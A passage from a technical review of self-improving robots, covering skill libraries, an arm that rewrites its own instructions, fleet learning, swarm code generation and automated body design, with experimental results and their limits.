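The detailed records brought the largest gain. On LIBERO-Pro, a set of simulated tasks with moved objects or changed instructions, they raised average success from 14% to 62%, and the search raised it further to 72%. Without the search, newer language models reached 96–99%. These models sometimes found new strategies. In one task, the gap under a shelf is too low for a hand holding an upright book. The older model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a program that never succeeded, but Claude Opus 5.5 wrote one that knocked the book flat and pushed it under, which worked in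 68% of trials. Lu and colleagues, rather than ASPIRE itself, chose and installed the newer models.

These high scores are weak evidence that old repairs help with new tasks. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) explains that ASPIRE developed 60 separate programs for three groups of LIBERO-Pro tasks and practised each program on the same kind of disturbance it later faced in the test. A better test had ASPIRE build its library on 90 short tasks and then write programs for longer ones without debugging. ASPIRE succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 4% for an earlier coding agent, and larger libraries gave better results.

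Lu and colleagues also tested whether three skills learned in simulation would help a coding agent program a real two-armed robot of a different design. The agent still had to debug its programs on the robot.

| Task on the real robot | Successes without the skill | Successes with the skill | Text processed before the first success (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 8.7 without, 5.1 with |
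| Lift a drinks can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 61.9 without, 6.6 with |
| Open and push a drawer | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | No success after 334.9 without, 81.7 with |

The comparison is encouraging because the skills saved effort on all three tasks, although people chose which skill to supply for each.

In another experiment, the real robot learned to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. It failed to solve the cube in its first episode, then solved it in the next two. The average time per completed turn fell from about 17 minutes to 8 and then 3. A person gave initial guidance, scrambled the cube and reset the scene between episodes. With only one sequence of three episodes, it's hard to know how much of the gain would recur. The last episode also had 25 turns, compared with three in the first, so any time the robot took to work out how to start was averaged over more turns.

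The library might also help ASPIRE improve faster. Lu and colleagues let the agent work again on five low-scoring tasks, this time with the completed library. Success across all 20 tasks rose from 74.6% to 82.2%, and success on two drawer tasks rose from 0% to 52% and 72%. However, the agent also got more debugging time, so the result does not isolate the benefit of the library.

The methods for diagnosing failures, searching for programs and admitting skills stayed the same throughout. The fixed set of functions also limits what ASPIRE can do. If a task needs sensing or movement that the functions do not provide, the agent must find a clumsy substitute or people must add a function.

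### An arm that rewrites its own instructions

In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Zhanjiang Yang and Xinan Xu tested how far a robot could improve by changing only the text that its language model reads. The model controlled a simulated six-jointed arm through nine tools. Two measure the scene, one answers questions about the camera image, and one reports the robot's state. Two move the tip of the gripper, and the other three open the gripper, close it and send the arm home. The tasks included sorting, swapping and stacking objects on a table.

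The system could rewrite two lists, one of rules and one of facts. Rules gave general advice and were not allowed to contain numbers or name particular objects or tasks. Facts described the arm and its tools, and every number in a fact had to match a measurement that the fact cited. For example, one fact gave the arm's reach as 0.12 to 0.46 m from its base. A language model, called the proposer, used records of failed tasks to write new versions of both lists.

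An automatic gate discards facts without proper citations and blocks lists with forbidden rules. The procedure then runs 24 validation tasks three times with the old lists and three times with the new ones. It keeps the new lists if they lead to at least three more successes in 72 episodes and no more unsafe episodes (those in which the arm or gripper touches the table) than the old lists. A change with no real effect would meet the three-episode margin about 28% of the time. Yang and Xu therefore measured the gains on 33 held-out tasks that required different sequences of skills, running each task three times for a total of 99 episodes.

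The starting harness passed 42 of the 99 held-out tests. Five improvement runs produced harnesses that passed 60 to 84, or 18 to 42 more. Yang and Xu tried three of these harnesses on a second held-out set, where they passed 38 to 40 more tests than the starting harness. A simpler method that kept every new set of lessons, without a gate or validation, fell from 42 passes to 24. Its lessons had begun to include the names of training tasks and specific heights, and its held-out score fell while its training score was still rising.

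The improved harnesses mainly used the language model more efficiently. The experiment allowed 14 requests per task, and in each request the model could write a short script that called several tools. The starting harness tended to use a request for only one or two movements. A typical learned rule was to put a whole pick-and-place sequence into a single request. The four improved harnesses that Yang and Xu analysed made at least as many tool calls as the original but used 14 to 26% fewer requests, so they ran out of requests less often.

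This result depended on the request budget. With unlimited requests, the starting harness already solved 47 of 51 pilot tasks, which left little to improve. With 20 requests instead of 14, three of the improved harnesses still passed 15 to 21 more held-out episodes than the original. However, the tasks did not take less time on average, because each request involved more work. On a real arm, where objects slip and movements are less exact, skipping observations might also do more harm than good. When Yang and Xu tested a different language model, it passed 13 episodes with one improved harness and 21 with the starting harness, so the learned advice suited a particular combination of model and robot.

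No person edited the system during a run, but Yang and Xu redesigned the improvement procedure twice between runs, partly after seeing held-out results. Six later runs used a fixed design and give cleaner evidence. Four of them gained 24 to 42 passes on the first held-out set, and the other two kept the starting harness. These results support a gain across tasks for one simulated arm, which is level L3 on the scale of Zhou and colleagues.

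### Testing a revised improvement procedure

The proposer follows a method text, which tells it how to analyse failures and write rules. Yang and Xu also let the system rewrite this text, and so change its own improvement procedure. A new method had to produce better harnesses than the old one in two short improvement runs.

In the first attempt, the system tried three new methods and kept none. They were full of instructions for operating this particular robot arm, such as how high to hover, instead of advice on how to learn. Yang and Xu then added a gate requiring the method to apply to any robot. In the second attempt, the system kept one of three rewrites. The rewrite it kept instructed the proposer to group failures by the requests they wasted and to fix the largest recurring cause first.

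The new method's harnesses passed 112 of 144 episodes, while the old method's passed 83. But the old method's harnesses had passed 117 in the first attempt, with almost the same wording. Their lower score in the second attempt came largely from one poor run, so the new method's lead may be partly due to luck.

Yang and Xu therefore ran each method three more times from the same starting harness and with the same budget. Across the three runs, the new method's harnesses passed 229 of 297 episodes on the first held-out set, while the old method's passed 166. On the second set, the new method's harnesses passed 214 and the old method's passed 138. The new method found an improvement in all three runs and the old method in only one, which suggests that the benefit, if real, was in finding improvements more reliably.

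Three runs per method were too few to settle whether the new method was better. If the methods were equally good, each of the 20 ways of dividing the six run scores into two groups of three would be equally likely. On the first held-out set, three of the 20 favour the new method at least as strongly as the actual result, a probability of 0.15. On the second set, two do, giving 0.10. Even if every new run had beaten every old one, the probability would have been 0.05.

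The new method also failed a safety criterion that Yang and Xu had set before the test, which required its harnesses to cause no more unsafe episodes than the old method's. Its harnesses caused two, while the old method's caused none. Both episodes came from the same harness, which is too little evidence to show that the new method is more dangerous. Two of the old method's three runs had also kept the starting harness, which ran out of requests more often and so had fewer chances to touch the table.

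### The finger part that no tool reported

Across all the experiments, seven held-out episodes ended with the gripper touching the table, and all seven involved improved harnesses. Yang and Xu replayed them and found the same cause each time. The rear of the right finger extends 12 mm below the gripper tip, but the tools report only the position of the tip.

In six of the episodes, the model had moved the tip to 12 mm above the table, which left the finger less than a millimetre clear. The gripper then moved slightly as it closed, and the finger touched the table. In the seventh, the gripper had tilted by 8.5 degrees, and the finger touched the table while the tip was still 20 mm above it.

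The gate rejects any fact that does not cite a measurement. This rule makes the facts trustworthy, but it also kept this hazard out of them because no tool measures the finger. The proposer could see that an episode was unsafe and could have advised more clearance, but it could not tell how much. Yang and Xu recommend building the limit into the software that moves the arm, where the system cannot change it. The self-models described earlier might also help, although their errors of several millimetres would be too large for such small clearances.

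A general problem for self-upgrading robots is that an improvement can expose a flaw that had not mattered before. As the harness improved, the arm completed more movements and came closer to the table, which exposed one. A validation test can catch such a flaw only if the arm makes contact during the test.

### Whether any system has shown physical recursive self-improvement

Zhou and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that none of the systems they surveyed had met their definition of self-improvement. They found that few systems change their improvement procedure, and fewer still show that the change helps. Better performance is not enough, because it may come from more experience or a better starting point, so the definition requires a matched comparison meant to rule out those explanations. Each system described here lacks part of the required evidence.

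| System | Lasting change to the improvement procedure | Gain on different tasks | Matched comparison of old and new procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Reward code | Not shown | No |
| ENPIRE | Training code | Not shown in the pin-insertion test | No |
| ASPIRE | None | Yes, from the skill library | Does not apply |
| Yang and Xu's arm | Method text | Yes for the harness, uncertain for the method | Yes, with three runs each |

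The arm that Yang and Xu described in November 2026 is the most serious challenge to the verdict. Their system changed its own procedure, and they made a matched comparison. But the advantage could still be due to chance, and only one change to the procedure succeeded. Another survey from that month, *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), also finds that most work achieves self-improvement but few systems make a recursive update. The verdict still stands, although the remaining gap is partly due to a lack of trials.

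### Which difficulties come from the physical world

Programs that rewrite their own code have produced stronger evidence. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own tools and ways of working while its language model stays fixed. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) summarises its published results. Over 80 rounds, its success rate at fixing real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. It reached 39% when the agent that designed the changes was kept fixed, which suggests that improving that agent helped. People still set the outer loop, including the tests and the rule for choosing which agents to develop further.

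Only about half of the agents it generated could still edit code properly. This matters little for a program, because the system can discard a broken copy and start again from a good one, but a robot with a broken controller may drop what it is holding or damage itself before anyone restores the old version. According to Luo and colleagues, a digital agent can also often check its work by running tests and start each trial from a fresh copy, while a robot has to judge success through its sensors, put objects back after each trial, and cope with wear that changes the conditions.

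The robot experiments ran into several of these difficulties. ENPIRE needed human help to build its success checks and reset routines, and ASPIRE needed a person to reset the cube. Time is another constraint. Yang and Xu recorded 12,528 simulated episodes, which would take one arm about 180 hours at 52 seconds each, the average for the starting harness on the first held-out set. This estimate excludes the time needed to reset a real table.

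Other difficulties would remain even if physical trials were free. In Yang and Xu's simulator, a task's outcome had about a one in four chance of changing between two identical runs. A more capable robot collective would also not necessarily be better at upgrading itself. In *RSI-Env* (2026), a purely digital experiment, a language model sometimes improved itself more than two stronger models improved it. In one setting, it reached 18.0% on a test of computer tasks by improving itself, against 13.5% and 6.7% when the stronger models improved it. On a mathematics test, it reached 70% when one of the stronger models improved it, against 60% by improving itself. In two other settings, the stronger models used only about one to seven of their 30 hours, while the model improving itself used at least 24, so working longer may explain part of the difference.

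## Experiments on robots that learn as a group

A group can gather physical experience much faster than one robot. The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) made 9,834 real attempts at packing a phone into its box in just under seven hours of work. A group also encounters a wider range of conditions than one robot.

Robots can share what they learn by passing controllers directly to one another or by sending their experience to a central computer that trains one policy for all of them. Some researchers have also let a swarm request new code from a language model.

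### Controllers that spread from robot to robot

In embodied evolution, the robots' controllers evolve on the robots themselves. Ficici and colleagues coined the term in 1999. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) defines it by three features: no central authority chooses which controllers survive, the controllers change while the robots are in use, and all the robots evolve at the same time in a shared environment.

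Suppose the warehouse fleet used this method to improve its grip. Each robot would start with its own settings, perhaps random ones, and count its drops. Whenever two robots passed in an aisle, they would exchange settings and drop counts, and each would store what it received. At the end of the day, each robot would pick some of the best settings it had collected, mix them, change a few values at random, and use the result the next day. Good settings would gradually spread, even though no computer ever compared all 200 robots.

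Evolution favours whatever spreads. Settings that kept a robot near the charging station would reach many other robots, and might spread even if that robot moved few parcels. Scores are also noisy, because a robot that tries new settings on awkward bags will look worse than one that gets padded envelopes. Some systems therefore retest promising controllers. A robot's contribution to a group task is harder to score. In one of Bredeche and colleagues' examples, every robot heads for the largest patch of food, which may seem sensible for each robot but may not bring the most food home.

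Early experiments used fewer than ten robots, but from 2010 researchers simulated groups of 100 or more. By the time of the review, these groups had learned to navigate, keep watch over an area and gather objects. Bredeche and colleagues concede that such simple tasks are of limited practical interest.

Testing every candidate controller on a real robot can take days, and a bad one can damage the robot. In 2019, Jones, Winfield and colleagues avoided both problems by running the evolution in simulation, on computers the robots carried (*Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors*). Their Teraflop Swarm had nine small wheeled robots, which together could perform more than a trillion calculations per second. The robots had to push a frisbee in one direction across a small arena.

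Each robot kept 256 candidate controllers and scored them in a simulation of the whole swarm. It kept the best, recombined and altered some of the others, and broadcast its top controller. It also replaced its eight weakest candidates with strong ones from other robots. Every two minutes, it loaded its best candidate and used it on the real frisbee.

Jones and colleagues ran the experiment 20 times, for 16 minutes each. On average, the frisbee barely moved in the right direction under the first evolved controllers, but moved at about 1.1 cm per second under the last ones. In four runs, the swarm ended up pushing it the wrong way. The average score in simulation was more than twice the average with real robots, so the sim-to-real gap was still large. People wrote the scoring rule and put the frisbee back in the centre when it reached either end of the arena. An external tracking system told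 each robot its heading and the positions of its neighbours.

In the run with the best simulated score, one controller spread to seven of the nine robots. Jones and colleagues had chosen a type of controller that people can read, and they found that only nine of this one's 134 parts affected the robots' behavior. They worked out how it operated and then made the final improvement by hand.

### Fleets that train one shared policy

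In fleet learning, each robot uploads recordings of its attempts to a central computer, which trains one policy on all the recordings and sends back new versions while the robots keep working. *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train ten two-armed robots to restock shelves, fold laundry and assemble boxes. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 16 robots and to longer jobs such as brewing tea. The 96-robot experiment followed in October.

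| System | Robots | Training time | Result | Human help during fleet training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 10 | 3 hours | 94–98% success on three groups of tasks | People took over when a robot was about to fail |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | 4 hours | Average score of 0.95 on eight tasks, up from 0.88 | People took over when a robot needed correcting |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | 96 | 1 working day | Phone packing rose from 79.2% to 98.3% | People labelled each attempt and reset the scene |

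Practice on real robots improved performance far more than additional demonstrations did. Pan and colleagues gave another 80 hours of human demonstrations to a policy that had received half the usual initial training, which raised its success rate from 58% to 61%. Three hours of fleet learning raised it from 57% to 80%. Human corrections during fleet learning directly addressed this particular policy's mistakes, which the demonstrators could not have anticipated.

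Wang and colleagues' policy used reinforcement learning to learn from failures as well as successes. It scored 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a policy trained only to imitate people. But reinforcement learning on old recordings had already raised the score to 0.88 before the fleet started, so fleet learning added 0.07. It helped most on the four long tasks, where the average score rose from 0.79 to 0.91.

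The gains generally rose with fleet size. Pan and colleagues trained a policy for three hours to restock shelves, and it reached 80.5% success with one robot, 88.7% with two and 92.5% with four. One robot took 174 minutes to reach 80%, while four took 72. Using four times as many robots therefore made learning only 2.4 times as fast and raised total robot time from 174 minutes to 287, although Pan and colleagues call the speedup near-linear.

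In the 96-robot experiment, each robot practised for the same length of time regardless of fleet size, so larger fleets also collected more data. The results therefore show that more experience helped, but not that experience from 96 robots is better than the same amount from 16. On phone packing and stool assembly, training with only eight robots left the policy worse than it was at the start.

Training a policy equally on all of its fleet's successes can make it worse, perhaps because they mostly show steps that the policy already performs well. The system in *Learning from Fleet Experience* therefore takes the last few seconds before a failure, searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments, and trains more often on what the robots did there. A robot that fumbles a charger can thus learn from another that placed it correctly. With 16 robots, this method raised the policy's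 score on phone packing from 79.2% to 86.7%. Without the search, training equally on all successes lowered the score to 64.2%.

Large fleets also need software that tolerates frequent interruptions. Some part of the 96-robot fleet broke down every 22 minutes on average, but the other robots carried on, and the fleet lost only 1.3% of total robot time to faults. The researchers calculated that if the system had waited for every robot to finish an attempt before each update, the fleet would have collected only a third as much experience.

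All three fleets needed people to improve. Even the largest, which needed no human corrections at this stage, relied on operators to label and reset about 24 attempts a minute. That dependence puts all three at level L0 on Zhou and colleagues' scale. People also designed the training procedures, which the fleets did not revise. The failure detectors described earlier might eventually replace the human labels, but the detectors' errors would then enter every robot's training.

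### Swarms that ask for new code

In *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms*, Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2026) propose that swarms could write new code during a mission when a robot's program has no way to handle a situation. More practice does not help a robot in that case. Foundation models are large neural networks, trained on very broad data, that can process and generate text or images. In the article's main illustration, a robot sees a loose bolt but has no function for handling it. A model on board writes the function and shares it with the swarm, and the robots use it. The article is a viewpoint in *Science Robotics* and reports no new experiments.

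Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich (2025), from the same Brussels laboratory, had already demonstrated a simpler version in *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms*. They had a swarm move forward in a square formation without any code for avoiding obstacles. When the swarm got stuck, its leader sent a description of the situation to DeepSeek R1, an external language model, and asked for better code. The leader installed the new code and sent it to its neighbours, which passed it on until the whole swarm was running it.

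Self-upgrading worked in a single demonstration with six real robots, and a simulated swarm of 34 completed the task in 17 of 20 trials. The swarm detected a need, obtained a design and installed it without human help. But Zhu and colleagues had created the need by leaving out the obstacle code, and they had written the rule for recognising that the swarm was stuck and most of the message to the model. The swarm also skipped the testing stage of the upgrading loop, so every robot adopted new code that had not been tested.

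Strobel and colleagues propose checking generated code for errors, for security flaws and for whether it produces the intended group behaviour. The last check is the hardest, because each robot runs its own program and the group's behaviour emerges from the robots' interactions. Robots could simulate the code first, but no simulation covers every real situation. In the team's earlier software, described in *LLM2Swarm* (2024), a person judged whether the simulated swarm behaved correctly. When the researchers showed ChatGPT-4o a video of robots wandering at random, it labelled the movement as successful flocking. Newer models may well do better.

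The viewpoint also calls for models that run on the robots, because a swarm underground or in space may have no outside connection. Both demonstrations relied on external models, but Strobel and colleagues did run a very small language model on a cheap single-board computer, where it produced 10 to 12 tokens (short pieces of text) per second.

### The risks of sharing updates

Even robots of the same model differ in calibration and wear, so an update that helps one may not suit another. *Learning from Fleet Experience* tested its policies on two robots that had supplied no training data, and the 98.3% success rate comes from those two. In an earlier training stage that used human corrections, practising on a single robot sometimes made the policy worse on others. Variety in the training fleet therefore seems to help a policy cope with small differences between robots. The experiment did not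 mix different types of robot, and a working day is too short to show the effects of long-term wear.

In the warehouse, a robot with worn pads may need a firmer grip than one with new pads, so a single grip force would suit neither. The shared policy could take each robot's measured condition as an input, or each robot could keep a small set of its own corrections. Strobel and colleagues similarly suggest that different kinds of robots could run different models and carry out the same command in different ways.

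A bad update is more dangerous when it reaches every robot. In all three of Zhu and colleagues' failed trials, the new code removed the leader's ability to detect that other robots were stuck, so the leader did not request another fix and the swarm left some robots behind. Zhu and colleagues suggest more strictly separating code that the swarm can change from code that it cannot. Strobel and colleagues add that swarms could limit models to approved commands, block their access to critical parts such as the communication system, and watch for abnormal behaviour.

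Staged release limits the damage from a bad update by installing it on a few robots first. Suppose an update raises the warehouse's drop rate from 4% to 12%. It would cause 960 extra drops a day if installed on all 200 robots, but only 24 if installed on five. Those five would drop about 36 parcels a day instead of 12, which is enough to reveal the problem. The fleet could then restore the old version.

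Rare faults could still get through a trial. If an update makes a robot crush one parcel in every 10,000 lifts, five robots would take about 33 days on average to crush one, while the full fleet would crush more than one a day. A longer trial would catch more faults but delay useful updates. The fleet-learning experiments favored speed. Pan and colleagues' updates usually reached the robots within seconds or tens of seconds. Wang and colleagues also sent frequent updates to the whole fleet, and they acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety.

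More frequent updates are not always better, however. In the phone-packing experiment with 16 robots, updating the fleet every 500 training steps gave 86.7% success, compared with 75.0% for every 100 steps and 80.0% for every 1,500. Each setting was tested 120 times, so the gap between 500 and 1,500 steps could be due to chance. A short delay to test updates might therefore do little harm.

Sharing one policy also reduces variety. If all 200 warehouse robots approach a round bag in the same way, they may all fail, and none will try the approach that works. The Teraflop Swarm preserved some variety by letting each robot evolve its own population and exchange only a few candidates at a time. Stable specialists are harder to obtain and, according to Bredeche and colleagues, evolve only under very specific conditions.

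A fleet could keep several policies in service, perhaps with 160 robots using the best one and 40 using two alternatives. The fleet would lose some performance each day but would gain a fallback and a chance of finding a better approach. The alternatives would protect it less if all the policies learned from the same records, since errors in those records could affect them all.

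## Experiments on designing robot bodies automatically

If a fleet of robots has flat fingers that cannot hold round bags, it needs a different finger, and a computer can search for one in simulation. Even a good finger will drop bags if the program that controls the grip uses it badly, so the search has to cover both the finger and the program, an approach called co-design.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents*, surveyed more than a hundred recent studies. The most widely used approach nests one search inside another:

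$$\omega^* = \arg\max_{\omega} R(\pi^*_{\omega}, \omega), \qquad \pi^*_{\omega} = \arg\max_{\pi} R(\pi, \omega)$$

Here $\omega$ is a body, $\pi$ is a controller and $R$ is their score on the task. The inner search trains the best controller it can for one body. The outer search then compares bodies, each with its own trained controller.

### How the search works

The search first needs an encoding, a description of a body that a program can change. A direct encoding lists the body's features. In the survey's example of a two-legged walker, eight numbers give the width and height of the four leg segments. Studies of soft robots often use a grid in which each square is empty, rigid, soft, or an actuator that stretches horizontally or vertically. An indirect encoding stores rules for growing a body, such as "add a limb and mirror it". Indirect encodings tend to produce more varied and symmetrical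 bodies, while direct ones are better for fine adjustments.

New designs come from mutation, which changes one design at random, and crossover, which combines parts of two. The following invented example covers one generation of a search for the warehouse's new finger. Each finger is defined by its length and the depth of its curve, and the search starts with four fingers, A to D.

| Finger | Length (mm) | Depth of curve (mm) | Origin | Round bags held in 100 simulated lifts |
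|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | Present design | 22 |
| B | 80 | 10 | Random | 46 |
| C | 110 | 5 | Random | 31 |
| D | 60 | 15 | Random | 41 |
| E | 80 | 12 | B with a deeper curve | 52 |
| F | 80 | 15 | B's length with D's curve | 58 |

The computer trains a separate grip program for each of the first four fingers and counts the bags that each finger holds. It keeps B and D, discards A and C, and makes E by mutation and F by crossover. It then trains and scores E and F, and the next generation starts from them.

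Training the controllers takes most of the computation. One experiment described below scored 1,000 bodies and trained each one's controller for 512,000 simulated steps, a total of 512 million steps.

Other methods try to avoid this problem. Some search for the body and controller together, or use a simulator that calculates how a small change to each part would affect the score. Others generate bodies with grammars, neural networks or language models. A few open-ended methods also change the tasks, so that the robots keep facing new challenges.

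### Why the search settles too early

A new body often performs badly until its controller has learned to use it. If the search compares bodies too soon, it discards new designs that would have outperformed the others with more practice. The remaining bodies then resemble one another, and further mutations produce only small variations on them.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, measured this problem in simulated soft robots. They described each body's learning curve with two numbers:

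$$f(C) = A \tanh\left(\alpha \frac{C}{C^*}\right)$$

$C$ is the amount of training so far and $C^*$ is the amount needed for learning to level off. $A$ is the highest score the body can reach, and $\alpha$ is how quickly it gets there. Suppose one finger has $A = 7$ and $\alpha = 6$, and another has $A = 10$ and $\alpha = 2$. A third of the way through training, the first scores 6.7 and the second 5.8, so the search would keep the first. At the end of training, the first scores 7.0 and the second 9.6.

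Song and colleagues found two robot bodies whose ranking in a box-carrying task reversed with longer training. The faster learner was ahead after 1,000 rounds, a common stopping point in earlier work, but the slower one ended up with a much higher score. Among all the high-scoring bodies, the correlation between learning speed and final score was only 0.05. The result also casts doubt on a well-known 2021 finding that evolution seemed to favour bodies that learned faster, a trend Song and colleagues attribute to ending training too early.

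Longer training would solve the problem but make every search require more computation. Song and colleagues' method, AdaControl, trains each generation briefly and makes a provisional selection. If fast learners are over-represented among the survivors, it trains the whole generation for longer and checks again. It matched the results of full training with up to 80% less computation.

In 2018, Nick Cheney, Josh Bongard and colleagues proposed another remedy, morphological innovation protection, which shields new bodies from competition while their controllers adapt. In the finger search, a deeply curved finger would compete with the present design only after its grip program had time to improve. Some other methods preserve variety directly by keeping the best design of each type, such as the best short finger and the best long one, even if one type scores higher overall.

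A new body can also inherit its parent's controller, so it does not have to learn everything from scratch. This is easiest when the two bodies have the same joints and sensors. *Evolving Embodied Intelligence* (2026) explains that a mutation can change the layout of sensors and actuators, which often makes a controller with fixed inputs and outputs unusable. However, Song and colleagues warn that an inherited controller favours bodies similar to those it was trained on. For example, a grip program trained on flat fingers would give a slightly curved finger an advantage over a deeply curved one.

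### Three systems from 2026

*LACE-CRAFT* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines inheritance with design by a language model. It uses four copies of the model. The first studies recordings of the best robot so far and suggests why it falls short. The second proposes changes to the body, and the third writes reward functions for training the controller. The fourth combines their proposals into six candidates. Each candidate starts with the current best robot's controller and trains for a fixed time. The current best robot gets the same extra training, so that a new body can't win just by having trained longer.

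Wen and colleagues tested LACE-CRAFT on five simulated robots that had to move as far as possible from their starting point. They compared it with Debate2Create, in which language models also propose bodies and rewards but every controller starts from scratch. Both systems tried 30 new designs per robot. LACE-CRAFT's scores were 6% higher on a two-legged walker, 15% to 47% higher on three other robots, and 92% higher on a four-legged "ant".

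Better bodies account for only part of the gain on the ant. A new body raised the score by 35% in the second round, but in the next two rounds that same robot, with extra training, scored higher than every new body. The winning controller had gone through four training periods, compared with one for Debate2Create's. The published ant score was also the best of three complete searches, although even the worst scored 57% higher than Debate2Create's search.

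Inheritance helped most on the swimming robot and the two-legged walker. Without it, their scores fell to 44% and 59% of the full system's. On the other three robots, the full system scored only 8% to 16% higher. Since the three complete ant searches differed by as much as 16%, these smaller gains could be due to chance.

In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained one controller on many variations of a robot instead of training a new controller for each design. Alongside it, they trained a value function, a neural network that predicts how well the controller will perform with a given body. They then calculated how the prediction would change with each feature of the body and used this to adjust hundreds of features at once. The initial training took seven to nine hours, and each redesign after that took one to two minutes. The results matched or slightly exceeded those of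 methods that train afresh for every design.

Starting from randomly altered robots, the method often recovered most of the performance of the human-engineered originals. With a value function trained on 50 different robots, it produced designs that outperformed the original versions of a commercial four-legged robot and a humanoid. But when Bohlinger and Peters let the search move far from known designs, it found bodies with high predicted scores that performed very badly in the simulator. They therefore penalised distance from a reference design, which people usually have to supply.

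The method can also show which features limit a robot, and this would help a fleet decide what to upgrade. Many of the largest changes to the humanoid were to its nominal joint positions and to settings for how strongly its motors correct errors. Copying only the motor settings into one of the altered robots raised its score from 5.8 to 12.5. A fleet should therefore check whether a software change would be enough before it makes new parts.

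In *Bridging Body and Brain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026) used one compact code to guide a robot's body and its controller, so changing the code alters both, much as genes influence an animal's limbs and nervous system. Across twelve sets of simulated design problems, their system reached good designs 2.5 times as fast as existing methods and scored 69% higher on average.

### A design system that learns from past searches

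Most searches keep the best body and discard the lessons from the failed ones. *When Search Becomes Memory* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Auto-Robotist, a system that turns these lessons into written design skills. It designs two-dimensional soft robots on a grid. With five options for each square, a 10 by 10 grid allows more than $10^{69}$ arrangements, so knowing which structures tend to work could save much searching.

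Each skill has three parts:

- a general type of structure, such as a frame that supports a load
- rules about what helps and what fails, with the average gain recorded for rules that the system has tried
- the tested bodies that support those rules

The rules describe relationships between parts, not exact positions. For example, a rule might recommend bracing a column of actuators with a rigid frame at the side, which makes sense on a grid of any size.

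In each generation, the language model proposes 15 bodies by applying skills to the best designs so far, and random mutation produces another 10. The system trains a controller for each body and compares its score with its parent's. It then adds a skill if the successful bodies share a new structure, revises the rules based on the results, and merges skills that describe the same idea.

The system chooses more often the skills that have worked before. After $n$ uses with gains $g_1, \dots, g_n$ over the parent design, a skill's weight is

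$$w = \frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{clip}(g_i/2,\, 0,\, 1)}{2 + n}$$

where "clip" turns negative values into 0 and values above 1 into 1. An unused skill has a weight of 0.5. Three gains of at least two points raise the weight to 0.8, while three failures lower it to 0.2. A failed skill therefore still has some chance of another trial.

Wang, Xu and colleagues first tested Auto-Robotist with an empty library and a grid of 5 by 5 squares. On average, it scored higher than an ordinary evolutionary search on all seven tasks, although some differences were tiny. It scored 9.55 against 9.54 for walking, but 8.19 against 6.40 for carrying an object. It also needed fewer trials to reach the evolutionary search's final score.

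They then gave the skills from the small grid to a new search on a 10 by 10 grid. One version received only the written skills, and another also received a successful small body as an example.

| Task on the larger grid | Evolutionary search | Auto-Robotist with skills | Auto-Robotist with skills and an example body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 9.31 | 9.72 | 10.98 |
| Crossing a bridge | 2.46 | 2.33 | 3.69 |
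| Balancing | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Carrying | 1.38 | 5.69 | 7.22 |
| Climbing | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Jumping | 5.94 | 7.24 | 6.83 |
| Pushing | 8.47 | 8.36 | 8.83 |

With both the written skills and the example body, Auto-Robotist did better on six tasks and tied on the seventh. With the written skills alone, it did better on three tasks and slightly worse on four. The example body therefore seems to provide some of the benefit, particularly for climbing and crossing a bridge.

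The largest gain, on carrying, partly reflects a poor result for the evolutionary search, which scored only 1.38 after testing 1,000 large bodies. The best small body from its earlier search scored 3.41 when enlarged by turning each square into four. But Auto-Robotist's small carrier scored only 0.16 when enlarged, so Auto-Robotist's success on the larger grid cannot be due to copying the old shape.

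The skill library is part of Auto-Robotist's improvement procedure, because it guides the choice of new bodies and robots don't use it while working. Auto-Robotist writes and revises the library without human help, and the changes last, so in that sense the system changes how it designs bodies.

The comparison between Auto-Robotist and the evolutionary search does not isolate the effect of the library. Auto-Robotist had both the library and a language model, which may already have contained useful information about frames and supports, while the evolutionary search had neither. A fairer test would run Auto-Robotist on the larger grid twice, once with the library from the small grid and once with an empty one, but Wang, Xu and colleagues do not report one. The version with imported skills also benefited from the 250 to 750 bodies tested in the earlier search.

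The evidence for recursion is weaker still. The language model and the instructions for adding, revising and merging skills stayed fixed, so Auto-Robotist could accumulate design knowledge without getting better at acquiring it. The experiment also included only one transfer, from a small grid to a larger one. A longer series, in which each search passed its library to the next, could show whether the gains grow, stay the same or run out.

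### From a simulated body to a hardware upgrade

Few automatically designed robot bodies have been built. The survey by Wang, Chen and colleagues lists about 50 systems that use a nested search, only eight of which were tested on real hardware. Most of the others design simulated robots to walk, crawl or swim. Wang, Xu and colleagues; Song and colleagues; and Bohlinger and Peters did not build any of their designs.

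Wen and colleagues built a four-legged robot using a separate process that turned a picture into parts, so the robot does not show that the five simulated improvements carry over to hardware. People designed the screw holes and fastenings, and removed the head and tail to simplify printing. The robot walked indoors under its own control, but thin connections tended to break because nobody had simulated the stresses on the parts. The body has a mount for an arm, but the robot walked without one, and early attempts to handle objects with the arm went poorly. Wen and colleagues did not measure how closely the robot's walking matched the simulation.

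The sim-to-real gap is harder to close for a body than for a controller, because a controller can be adjusted through trials on the real robot, while a finger that is too weak has to be made again. Friction, flexible materials, sensor noise and delays all differ from the simulation, and the finished parts differ from the drawings.

Searching through many designs widens the gap between simulation and reality, because the winner is often a body whose score the simulator overestimates. Suppose the warehouse simulates 100 fingers that would all drop 3% of bags in reality, and the simulator's estimates have random errors of about half a percentage point. The best-scoring finger would typically appear to drop only about 1.75%. The fleet would make 200 pairs of it and see no improvement. Testing the best few designs on real bags first would prevent this.

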